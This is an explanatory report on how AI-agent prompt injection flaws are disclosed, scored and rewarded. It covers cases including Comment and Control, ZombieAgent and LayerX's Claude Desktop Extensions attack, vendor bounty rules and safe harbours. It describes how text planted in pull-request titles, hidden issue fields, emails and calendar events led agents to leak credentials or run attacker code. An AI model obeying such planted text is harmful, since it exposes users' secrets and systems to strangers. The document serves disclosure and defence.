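Suppose an outside researcher, rather than the vendor, finds the two scenarios in which the invoice assistant pays a stranger. Any firm that uses the assistant could lose money the same way. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher's report goes through these steps:

1. Report: the researcher tells the vendor privately what goes wrong and how to reproduce it.
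2. Triage: the vendor checks that the flaw is real, decides how serious it is and passes it to whoever can repair it.
3. Fix: the vendor changes the product and tests the change.
4. Embargo: while this is going on, both sides keep the details secret until an agreed date.
5. Publication: the vendor issues an advisory, usually with a CVE, and the researcher publishes the findings.

A deadline keeps the vendor from delaying indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and normally withholds the details for another 30 if they meet that deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors work together, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Both make exceptions, for example when attackers are already using the flaw.

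### Where prompt injection strains the procedure

The researcher first has to find out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

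At triage, the vendor tries to reproduce the attack, which may not work every time. If the malicious invoice succeeds one time in five, a vendor who tries it three times has a 0.8^3 = 51% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might reject a valid report. With ten tries, that chance falls to about 11%. CVSS doesn't help much, since it rates attack complexity only as low or high and has no field for a success rate.

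A reporter can help by stating how many times they tried the attack, how many times it worked and exactly which product they attacked, but reporting forms often don't ask for these details. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers need to know the model, its version, the location and how the reporter accessed it, because the same model may run on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

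A fix is just as hard to confirm. If the vendor's change cuts the success rate from 20% to 2%, ten repeat attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, and the vendor may conclude that the flaw is gone. An attacker whose invoice reaches 1,000 assistants would still hijack about 20 of them, and rewording the invoice might raise the success rate again.

The embargo is complicated because one technique may work on many vendors' agents. If the first vendor with a fix announces it, attackers learn what to try on the others, but if it waits for the slowest vendor, its customers don't hear about a danger they could already have avoided. Someone also has to tell every vendor, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

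Flaws are published on the assumption that users can check which version they have. The security company Radware found a prompt injection flaw in ChatGPT, which it named ZombieAgent. A malicious email could make ChatGPT send out a user's data or store instructions in its memory. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware said that OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 but did not say how. ChatGPT users couldn't have stayed on the old version, but they might have wanted to look through what ChatGPT had stored in its memory before that date.

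Google's Gemini had a similar flaw in its calendar feature. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how an invitation could lie dormant until the user asked about their schedule. Gemini would then copy the user's private meetings into a new event, which in many company calendars the attacker could read. Miggo Security reported the flaw privately, and Google dealt with it before Miggo published. This is roughly the best the ordinary procedure can achieve for a hosted product, because the route is closed, nobody has to install anything, and outsiders know about the flaw from the finder's write-up.

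A hosted product can still have a CVE, as EchoLeak does, even when customers have nothing to install.

### Comment and Control

The best-documented dispute over these steps concerns three agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. On most public projects, anyone can open an issue (a problem report) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The GitHub Actions service can automatically run a program in response, and some projects use it to run an AI agent. The agent reads the outsider's text and also has access to the project's API keys and tokens, which are passwords for software.

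On 15 April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on this arrangement, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called it "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hijacked machines. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) preserves his post. In the attack, an outsider plants instructions in text on GitHub, and the agent follows them and posts the project's keys on GitHub, where the outsider can collect them.

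| Agent | Where the outsider writes | What the victim has to do | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Nothing | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and its comments | Nothing | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A part of an issue that the web page doesn't display | Assign the issue to Copilot | $500 |

Anthropic's product is a security tool that examines proposed code for weaknesses. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025 through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. Guan confirmed that it could, and in November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him. It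 also blocked one command the attack had used and added security advice to its documentation. But it told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

Google accepted the report on Gemini and paid the largest of the three bounties. The Next Web calls the amount undisclosed, but Guan gives it as $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google fixed the flaw by adding protective instructions to the system prompt. The agent kept the same tools.

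GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the longest to persuade. Its agent, Copilot, had the strongest protection of the three, with a filter that withholds passwords from the agent's commands, a scanner that looks for passwords in outgoing code, and a firewall. Guan got past all of them. The stolen data left through GitHub itself, which the firewall has to allow for Copilot to work. GitHub first closed the report, telling Guan that this was "a known issue" and that it could not reproduce it.

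Those two answers are hard to reconcile. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to keep these passwords from the agent. GitHub reopened the report, called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation", paid $500 in March 2026 and said it was exploring further restrictions. It seems to have changed its mind because Guan showed that the product was supposed to prevent this. Similar evidence could help others report attacks that work only some of the time.

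Most of what is known about the vendors' side comes from the replies that Guan quoted. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* says that all three vendors confirmed the findings. *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a post on the anonymous blog VibecodedThis, dates Google's resolution to October–November 2025 and the report to GitHub to February 2026. If these dates are right, Guan waited more than five months after reporting to Anthropic before going public, well past the usual 90 days, but only about two months after reporting to GitHub.

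When Guan published, none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE for what he had found.

### What users on old versions missed

A project that uses GitHub Actions can take the newest version of a tool each time or stay on one version, which is called pinning. Security experts often recommend pinning because it prevents an attacker who takes over a tool from slipping a malicious update into every project that uses it. If a vendor fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix therefore reaches projects that update automatically but misses some of the most careful ones, which stay on the version they pinned.

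Security teams normally rely on scanners to find old versions that have a CVE. The Next Web reports Guan's concern that users of the older versions may never learn they are exposed, because without a CVE a scanner has nothing to match. Anthropic published new security advice, but a programmer who set up the tool in September had no particular reason to reread the documentation in November.

Of the three products, this argument is strongest for Anthropic's tool, where there was a definite change to the code and users could have been told to update. For Gemini CLI Action, a notice could have told users to update and to remove tools the agent didn't need. GitHub supplies the software that runs Copilot Agent, so users can't get stuck on an old version. A notice could instead have told them to look back for issues with hidden text that somebody might already have assigned to Copilot, as Guan advised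 projects to do.

It isn't clear how many projects were at risk. By default, GitHub doesn't give passwords to programs triggered by pull requests from strangers' copies of a project. Guan says some projects do allow this, but he doesn't count them, and his post describes no victims. The Next Web writes of vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild" without linking that claim to any of these three. An advisory explaining which settings were dangerous would have let most readers find out in a few minutes that they were safe.

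### The advisories that followed

On 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy in a public vulnerability database, gives it the maximum severity of 10.0. The advisory covers different flaws from Guan's. They let an attacker get around Gemini CLI's rules about which folders to trust and which tools the agent may use. The advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

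The corresponding entry in the official CVE list, MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537*, resembles Comment and Control even less. It describes a malicious settings file that runs commands on the machine before the sandbox has started. As described, the attack doesn't require fooling a language model. It is closely related to SQL injection, and vendors have known how to fix and announce such flaws for decades.

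In its advisory, Google gave users on old versions the warning Guan had wanted. It explained that the Action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI, but that anyone who had pinned a version should upgrade and check their settings. The UAE Cyber Security Council then sent companies a notice listing the affected versions and the fixed ones (0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 of the Action), and asked them to pass it on to subsidiaries and partners.

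Anthropic followed the usual process in June 2026 for a flaw in Claude Code. The tool that fetches web pages was pre-approved to fetch any page on one popular site, including pages an attacker could create. An attacker who had already planted text in Claude's context could use those pages to send data out covertly, without a permission prompt for the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) shows that GitHub, which is authorised to issue CVEs for projects on its site, reserved the CVE number on 12 June and published the record on 23 June. Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed the flaw the same day.

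That listing, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), rates the flaw as medium. The earlier flaw got no public identifier, even though Anthropic itself had rated it 9.4. The two ratings may come from different raters using different versions of CVSS, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The June flaw was a mistake in a list of permitted sites, which Anthropic could correct in a numbered version, whereas the earlier one depended on a tool working more or less as designed.

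Novee presented its findings on all of these products at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. By then users had had more than three months to respond to Google's advisory and about six weeks for Anthropic's CVE. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), the vendors had fixed everything before the talk, including a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let an attacker rewrite the agent's standing instructions. Novee traced the flaws to the harness, not the models. Mynavi News mentions a CVE for only one of the three flaws Novee found in Claude Code. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) likewise lists several patches from Anthropic but only that one CVE.

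A quiet fix may also leave the underlying design unchanged. Microsoft later found that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a project's passwords when it processed untrusted content, the same general danger Guan had described. Guan also pointed out in his post that blocking one command leaves others with the same effect, though he told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

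### A CVE for every crossed boundary, or a documented limitation

Guan's complaint implies that vendors should issue a CVE and an advisory whenever outsiders can do something the product was meant to prevent, such as reading a project's passwords. The Next Web supports this by pointing out that a stolen GitHub token is equally useful to a thief whether it came from a prompt injection or an ordinary bug, and someone has to replace the token in either case.

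Some vendors prefer to document the behaviour as a known limitation. Anthropic said that its review tool was not hardened against prompt injection, and GitHub described the behaviour as a limitation of its architecture. Vendors have responded similarly to other kinds of flaw. When the security company XM Cyber showed that people with minimal permissions could take over powerful accounts in Vertex AI, Google's service for building AI systems, Google replied that the service was "working as intended", The Hacker News reported.

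There is a decent argument for not assigning a CVE to every prompt injection. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a CVE for an agent's general vulnerability to planted text would apply to every version of every agent, including future ones. Scanners would flag all of them permanently, and security teams would soon ignore the alerts. The Gray Swan contest alone produced thousands of successful attacks, and nobody wants a CVE for each. If a tool is only safe on text from trusted people, a buyer would learn more from a clear warning in its instructions than from a long list of CVE identifiers.

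The argument is much stronger for the model than for the product around it. Even if planted text easily fools the model, a vendor can decide whether an agent that reads strangers' text also holds the project's passwords and can run any command. A change to those permissions works however the attacker words the text, and the vendor can release it as a numbered version. The June CVE for Claude Code assumes that planted text may get in and attributes the flaw to the list of permitted sites.

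By that test, Anthropic had a good case for refusing a CVE called "the review tool is vulnerable to prompt injection", but not one that said the tool gave the agent far more access than a code review needs. Its refusal is also harder to defend because it rated the flaw 9.4, paid for the report and changed the code, and so was already treating the behaviour as more than a limitation.

GitHub's case is less clear-cut. GitHub described no completed fix, so an advisory couldn't have pointed to a safe version. But an outsider could get past three protections that GitHub had built and customers were presumably relying on. An advisory saying so would have let customers decide whether to keep assigning strangers' issues to Copilot, and it wouldn't have needed a CVE. A CVE matters more for Anthropic's and Google's tools, where a scanner could have used it to find projects still using an old version.

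Announcing a flaw that has no full fix can help attackers, because they read advisories too. This was a fair reason to say nothing in October 2025, but a much weaker one by 15 April 2026, when attackers could already read Guan's public post.

### Bargury's case against private reports

Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, thinks the argument about CVEs rests on a mistaken premise. In an April 2025 post on the blog mbgsec, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he objects to vendors asking researchers to report each successful injection privately.

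He argues that prompt injection can't be fixed, because if a vendor blocks one prompt, another that works will turn up, often on the same day. Announcing a "fix" therefore gives customers false comfort. It also hides the choice the vendor made for them about how much risk to accept for a more powerful agent, since an agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes it over. Vendors have made this choice differently, and customers can't judge it without seeing vivid examples of what goes wrong. Reporting a flaw privately delays those examples and gains nothing, because the vendor can't really fix the flaw.

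Bargury would treat injections like malware. Security teams share each new virus openly and quickly, usually as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He still wants private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, because vendors can fix those.

Comment and Control supports much of this. Anthropic blocked one command and Google added a few sentences to a prompt, which looks much like adding one virus to a blocklist. For about five months, the private procedure kept the owners of affected projects from learning that their agent could be used against them, and they got only a partial repair in return. In a public post, Guan told them what the vendors had not, including that they should give an agent only the tools and passwords its job requires.

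The comparison with malware is weaker when it comes to sharing attacks safely, though. A virus's hash lets defenders recognise copies without letting anyone rebuild it, but a prompt injection's hash would be nearly useless because changing one comma changes the hash. Publishing the text itself would give readers the attack. Defenders would have to share something in between, such as a description of the channel and the effect, and how much of the wording to withhold is disputed.

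Private reports can also do more than Bargury's title suggests. Novee's reports led to repairs in the harness that don't depend on the wording of an attack, and Google's customers could upgrade months before the conference talk. Bargury could fairly reply that these were architecture flaws, which he already exempts, but that exemption makes his rule hard to follow when a researcher is deciding whether to publish. When Guan first got Claude to print a password, he had one successful prompt. He had to investigate further, and then argue with GitHub, to show that a particular protection had failed. A researcher who publishes every successful prompt immediately will sometimes publish an architecture flaw by accident.

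A workable compromise is to report an attack privately whenever it gains access to something it shouldn't, and to set a publication date that doesn't depend on a complete fix. Vendors would have time to narrow the agent's permissions, and customers would still find out about the flaw. Bargury is probably right that a private report helps nobody when a prompt only gets a chatbot to say something silly.

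### One report for several vendors

Guan and his colleagues filed separate reports with Anthropic, Google and GitHub through two systems. The pattern probably affects other agents too, as Guan says, but no account of the case mentions anyone telling the makers of those agents before he published.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and several co-authors, had proposed a standard flaw report that a finder could send to every affected developer, along with shared infrastructure for distributing it. The paper deliberately defines "flaw" broadly, as any conditions that let a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. That definition would include GitHub's "known limitation", and it means a finder doesn't have to settle whether a prompt injection is a true vulnerability before reporting it.

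FLARE-AI is an attempt to build this. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and a demonstration version works online. A report on the invoice assistant would go through it roughly like this:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the process and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
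2. The form asks only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report can have up to 30.
3. The software writes a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read.
4. The researcher can download the report and leave it there, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases to send it to. The software suggests recipients based on the affected product. By default it stores nothing.

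Several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to FLARE-AI's routing. Two people from CERT/CC's parent division at Carnegie Mellon and one from Google are among the co-authors, which suggests that some recipients want it. FLARE-AI is open-source, so others can adapt its form. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes in the form, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports, faster triage or quicker fixes.

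The form would have solved only part of the problem in Comment and Control. Guan could have sent one report to all three vendors, but in October 2025 he didn't know that all three had the flaw. He found it in Anthropic's tool first, then looked for it in the others with his colleagues. Sending a copy to Google and GitHub then would have let each test its own agent, and GitHub might have started months earlier. But the form can't make a vendor issue an advisory, and it doesn't require anything of a vendor that replies "known limitation".

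Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the details during the embargo, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central channel could attract attackers looking for unfixed flaws. For most reports, a finder would be wise to pick a handful of recipients.

CERT/CC already provides a service that a form can't, because it contacts the affected vendors and sets a common publication date. It takes reports about any company's product, including anonymous ones. It can also assign a CVE itself, so a finder can ask it for one if the vendor declines. Its staff are used to flaws that affect many companies at once, since a bug in widely shared code may end up in hundreds of products.

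AI researchers seldom use a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues found that few of those they spoke to knew about CERT/CC or its counterparts, and they conclude that AI flaw reporting has not yet taken full advantage of these bodies. The obstacle is mostly habit, so using a coordinator is the easiest of the fixes to try. A coordinator could have sent one notice, on one date, to the owners of projects that used the three agents, with advice on permissions that applied to all of them. Anthropic, Google and GitHub could still have called the behaviour a limitation, but CERT/CC publishes its own notes and doesn't need their agreement.

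## What vendors accept as a vulnerability and how they protect reporters

Vendors usually decide in advance which flaws they accept as vulnerabilities and list them in a disclosure policy. The policy also covers what they pay for reports and whether they promise not to sue the people who find the flaws. Many vendors have no such policy for their AI products, and many of the existing policies are vague.

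### A survey of 264 vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (where websites list their security contacts), on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site.

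Piao and colleagues labelled the sections of each of the resulting 168 documents by topic, such as scope, rewards or safe harbour. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, they also sorted 422 passages by theme. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Ninety-six of the vendors (36%) offered no apparent way to report a flaw, not even an email address, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI. Among companies that build models, 8% had no reporting channel and 48% mentioned AI.

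The table shows how often policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection is in scope in 71% of the policies that mention it, but that is at most 10 of the 264 vendors, or about 4%. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept a report about it. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has no AI rules in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

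Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by the security property they break, so reporters have a practical reason to describe the effect first. Almost any policy covers a report that "an outsider can read another customer's files." If the report opens with "prompt injection" instead, the vendor may look for a rule about prompt injection and find none.

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws that have no demonstrated impact, and seven excluded behaviour they consider normal for a model. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk and two cited the lack of a possible patch. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That makes sense for a chatbot that says something rude, but much less for an agent that its user directs against other people.

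Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 just add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policy, and eight offer only a separate, unpaid reporting channel. The 115 "silent" vendors have policies that don't address AI. The other 103 are labeled "restrictive", which overstates their hostility, since 96 have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright.

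Some of the history in the study is doubtful. It dates a note on prompt injection in Asana's policy to 2020 (March in one passage, June in another), but Willison only coined the term in September 2022. The data end in August 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed their programmes since.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

In the survey, OpenAI was one of the eight vendors with only a side channel. It had argued that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", but on 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some of them. Google started a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Microsoft (2023) has had a severity table for AI flaws since August 2023, and Anthropic posted its current bounty policy in May 2026.

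| Vendor | Effect that qualifies | What sets severity or pay | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside text hijacks a victim's agent, which then does something harmful or leaks sensitive data | Severity and reproducibility, up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks; rude or easily found content |
| Google | An attacker changes a victim's account or data, or steals sensitive data, among other effects | The effect and the importance of the product, up to $20,000 before bonuses | Content problems such as hallucinations |
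| Microsoft | An attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user | Critical with no user interaction, Important with one or more clicks | Extraction of the system prompt |
| Anthropic | A flaw in infrastructure or code, with a working proof | Among other things, whether the flaw affects a core product | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |

Of the four vendors, only OpenAI sets a reproducibility threshold in these rules, requiring an injection to work at least 50% of the time. The email attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of OpenAI's tests would only just qualify. An invoice attack that works one time in five would fall short, although it could do a lot of damage if sent to many firms.

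The threshold makes triage easier, because staff can confirm a report in a few tries. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many tries a test needs. In a test of ten, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of reaching five successes, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of falling short. The rule also gives researchers a reason to strengthen a weak attack before they report it, which seems like a bad incentive. OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a definite remedy.

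Google used to handle many AI problems as "abuse risks". According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature that needs protection against large-scale misuse. Google's newer AI bug bounty covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). One example is planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door (OODA Loop, *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*).

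Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product, according to SecurityWeek. The payment therefore partly reflects how important the product is to Google, and is a poor guide to how much harm the attack would do to any one victim.

Microsoft's table is the easiest to apply to the invoice assistant. The flaw is Critical if a stranger's invoice triggers a payment without a click from anyone, and Important if the bookkeeper has to click "approve". If the invoice only adds a wrong account number to the list of payments due, the flaw is probably a "content-related issue" even if the bookkeeper then pays that account by hand, and Microsoft assesses such issues separately. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is but doesn't tie this to a success rate.

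Anthropic's policy never uses the term "prompt injection". Anthropic asks for steps that reproduce the flaw and a working proof of concept, and excludes problems with "model content and responses". A reporter therefore has to argue that the injection exposes a flaw in Anthropic's code, such as a failed permission check. Flaws in GitHub Actions, the setting of Comment and Control, count as "non-core" unless they affect a core product. Reports that lead only to a warning in the documentation may earn $100. Guan received the same amount in 2025, though these rules may not have applied then.

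A company that excludes jailbreaks from its published scope may still address them separately. Anthropic seeks universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the user asks for, through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

In their survey, Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid for these flaws on the same scale as others, nine paid more for them than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

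### The Claude Desktop Extensions case

In February 2026, the security company LayerX published details of a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions that Anthropic had declined to fix. These add-ons connect Anthropic's Claude to other software on a user's computer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to tools. Some extensions only fetch information, while others can run programs.

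LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack in which the attacker places instructions in a Google Calendar event. When the user makes a vague request for Claude to check the latest events and deal with them, Claude reads the event and uses another extension to download and run the attacker's code. The extensions run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox, so the attacker can take over the computer.

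LayerX reported more than 10,000 affected users across 50 extensions. But the demonstrated attack needed both a source of outside text and an extension that can run code, so fewer people may be exposed to it.

LayerX wrote that the flaw had "earned" a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, and some news reports repeated the number without saying who had assigned it. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who led the work, told Infosecurity Magazine for its article *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that he had set the score himself. Anyone can do this because the CVSS formula is public, but a vendor or a CVE authority might have scored the flaw differently.

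An attack can score 10 under version 3 of CVSS only if it needs no user interaction. LayerX calls its attack "zero-click", but it starts with a request from the user. If that request counts as interaction, the score is 9.6. If the scorer also rates the attack's complexity as high, because the attacker can't control what the user asks for, the score is 8.3. Both are still very serious scores, so the disagreement with Anthropic has little to do with the exact number.

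CVSS may be a poor way to compare such attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other rating systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. Scores hardly varied between types of attack, but three language models helped with the ratings, which could explain some of the similarity.

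### Who is responsible for a dangerous combination

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", arguing that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack only works on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. Allowing tools to run without prompts explains why LayerX saw no confirmation prompt even though Claude Desktop has permission controls.

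The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* gives a different reason. It attributes to LayerX the view that Anthropic wanted Claude to combine tools freely and that a fix would have made Claude less useful. Anthropic doesn't make this argument in the statements Infosecurity Magazine quotes, which concern the user's permissions, so it is best treated as LayerX's interpretation.

LayerX argues that Anthropic is responsible because Claude chose to combine the tools. A user who installs a tool for running code has agreed to run code for their own purposes, but not obviously to run whatever a stranger puts in a calendar event. LayerX sees no legitimate reason to pass calendar data to such a tool without asking the user at least once. Paz wants a "shared responsibility" model that states who secures which part of an AI tool.

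The debate soon went beyond the two companies. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts, but people disagreed about whether AI vendors should ship secure products or corporate security chiefs should adjust the settings. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro told The Decoder that a risk taken knowingly and under control is acceptable, but many people use these tools without much thought.

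LayerX has the better argument about default settings. Fifty extensions can form 1,225 pairs, and few users will work out which pairs are dangerous when each extension is harmless or useful by itself. Anthropic could label which of the 50 read outside text and which can run code, then require approval when text from the first group leads to an action by the second. This would tire users less than a prompt for every action. According to Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, the extensions were also marketed as sandboxed, a description LayerX disputes. If LayerX is right, users had even less reason to expect the danger.

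Claude Code has a mode that accepts every file edit automatically. If other software then runs one of the edited files, Anthropic's bounty policy holds the user who enabled the mode responsible. Anthropic has a stronger case when the user has seen a clear warning about this combination and switched off the approval prompt anyway.

Anthropic does fix ordinary coding mistakes in extensions. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution*, it patched several of its own extensions because they passed text to the operating system without sanitizing it. As in LayerX's attack, an attacker's code could then run on the user's computer. But each mistake was in a single component, so Anthropic could correct it without changing how Claude combines tools.

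Two later changes are relevant to the LayerX attack, though Anthropic doesn't present either as a response to it. In mid-2026, Anthropic (2026) removed the option to install extensions from local files in one edition of Claude Desktop, but this doesn't affect extensions from other sources. Administrators can also lock each tool in the MCP servers they deploy to "allow", "ask" or "blocked", according to Anthropic's documentation. If a code-running tool were set to "ask", a person would have to approve its use before a calendar entry could make it run code. This helps companies that have an administrator, but home users have no one to change the setting for them, so they have to know that the risk exists.

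### What a safe harbour promises

Testing an agent can involve accessing accounts and data in ways that anti-hacking laws forbid without permission. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour section in 67% of the policies that mention AI (about 32 of 48) and 18% of the others (about 22 of 120). Only about one in five of all 264 vendors makes the promise.

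Anthropic states in nearly identical clauses of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and its 2026 bounty policy that it will not pursue legal action if the researcher, "in our sole determination", has made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The researcher must also avoid other people's accounts, go no further than needed to prove the flaw and keep no data.

Nordic Institute's *Safe Harbor*, which isn't about AI, goes further. It declares such research authorised under anti-hacking laws, which could help if somebody other than the vendor questions the research, because hacking offences often depend on whether access was authorised. It also exempts the research from the parts of the organisation's usage rules that would get in the way, which could protect the researcher's account. Anthropic's clause includes neither protection, only a promise not to take legal action.

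The scope of the protection is also unclear for prompt injection. The 2025 policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", which could include planting text to see whether Claude obeys it. If the text exposes a flaw in the harness, the same test is ordinary security research. But the researcher doesn't know which it is until after the test, when it is too late to ask whether the protection applies.

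Anthropic also asks reporters not to tell any third party about a flaw without its written permission. Taken literally, this includes coordinators such as CERT/CC. A researcher who found the same flaw in Claude and Gemini could tell Google about Gemini, which Anthropic expressly allows, but would need permission to bring in a coordinator for both. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up the company's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", although reporters must give Google time to fix a flaw to qualify for a reward.

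No vendor can give permission for testing on behalf of another company. An agent test may involve one company's calendar, another's model and a third's payment service, and any of these companies could object. OpenAI requires tests of MCP risks to follow the terms of service of all third parties involved. A researcher reproducing something like the LayerX attack on an OpenAI product may therefore need to check several sets of terms first.

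### Safe harbours written for AI

Ordinary safe-harbour clauses fit AI research badly, so some researchers want clauses written for it. Longpre, Kapoor and others proposed in 2024 that AI developers protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. A researcher who loses an account can't continue the work or check a fix, and a ban is quicker and cheaper for a company than a lawsuit. Such a clause could also cover jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which many security policies exclude. HackerOne's records of vendors' policies now include a separate entry for an AI safe harbour, which is blank for Anthropic's 2026 policy.

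Vendors have difficulty telling researchers from attackers. The GTG-1002 operators got Claude to help them by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. If Anthropic had promised never to suspend anyone who claims to be doing research, they could have used the same claim to avoid suspension. Requiring researchers to register in advance makes such false claims harder. Anthropic already asks bounty hunters to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and to put their HackerOne name on each request, so it can recognise them without judging their motives from their prompts. But registration could put off people who find a flaw by accident or who want to stay anonymous.

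Even a generous AI safe harbour would be a promise by one company, so it couldn't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case or a customer from suing over exposed data. Protecting reporters from those risks would require a change in the law.

### The EU's reporting duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists 11 September 2026 as the start of mandatory reporting. Since then, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

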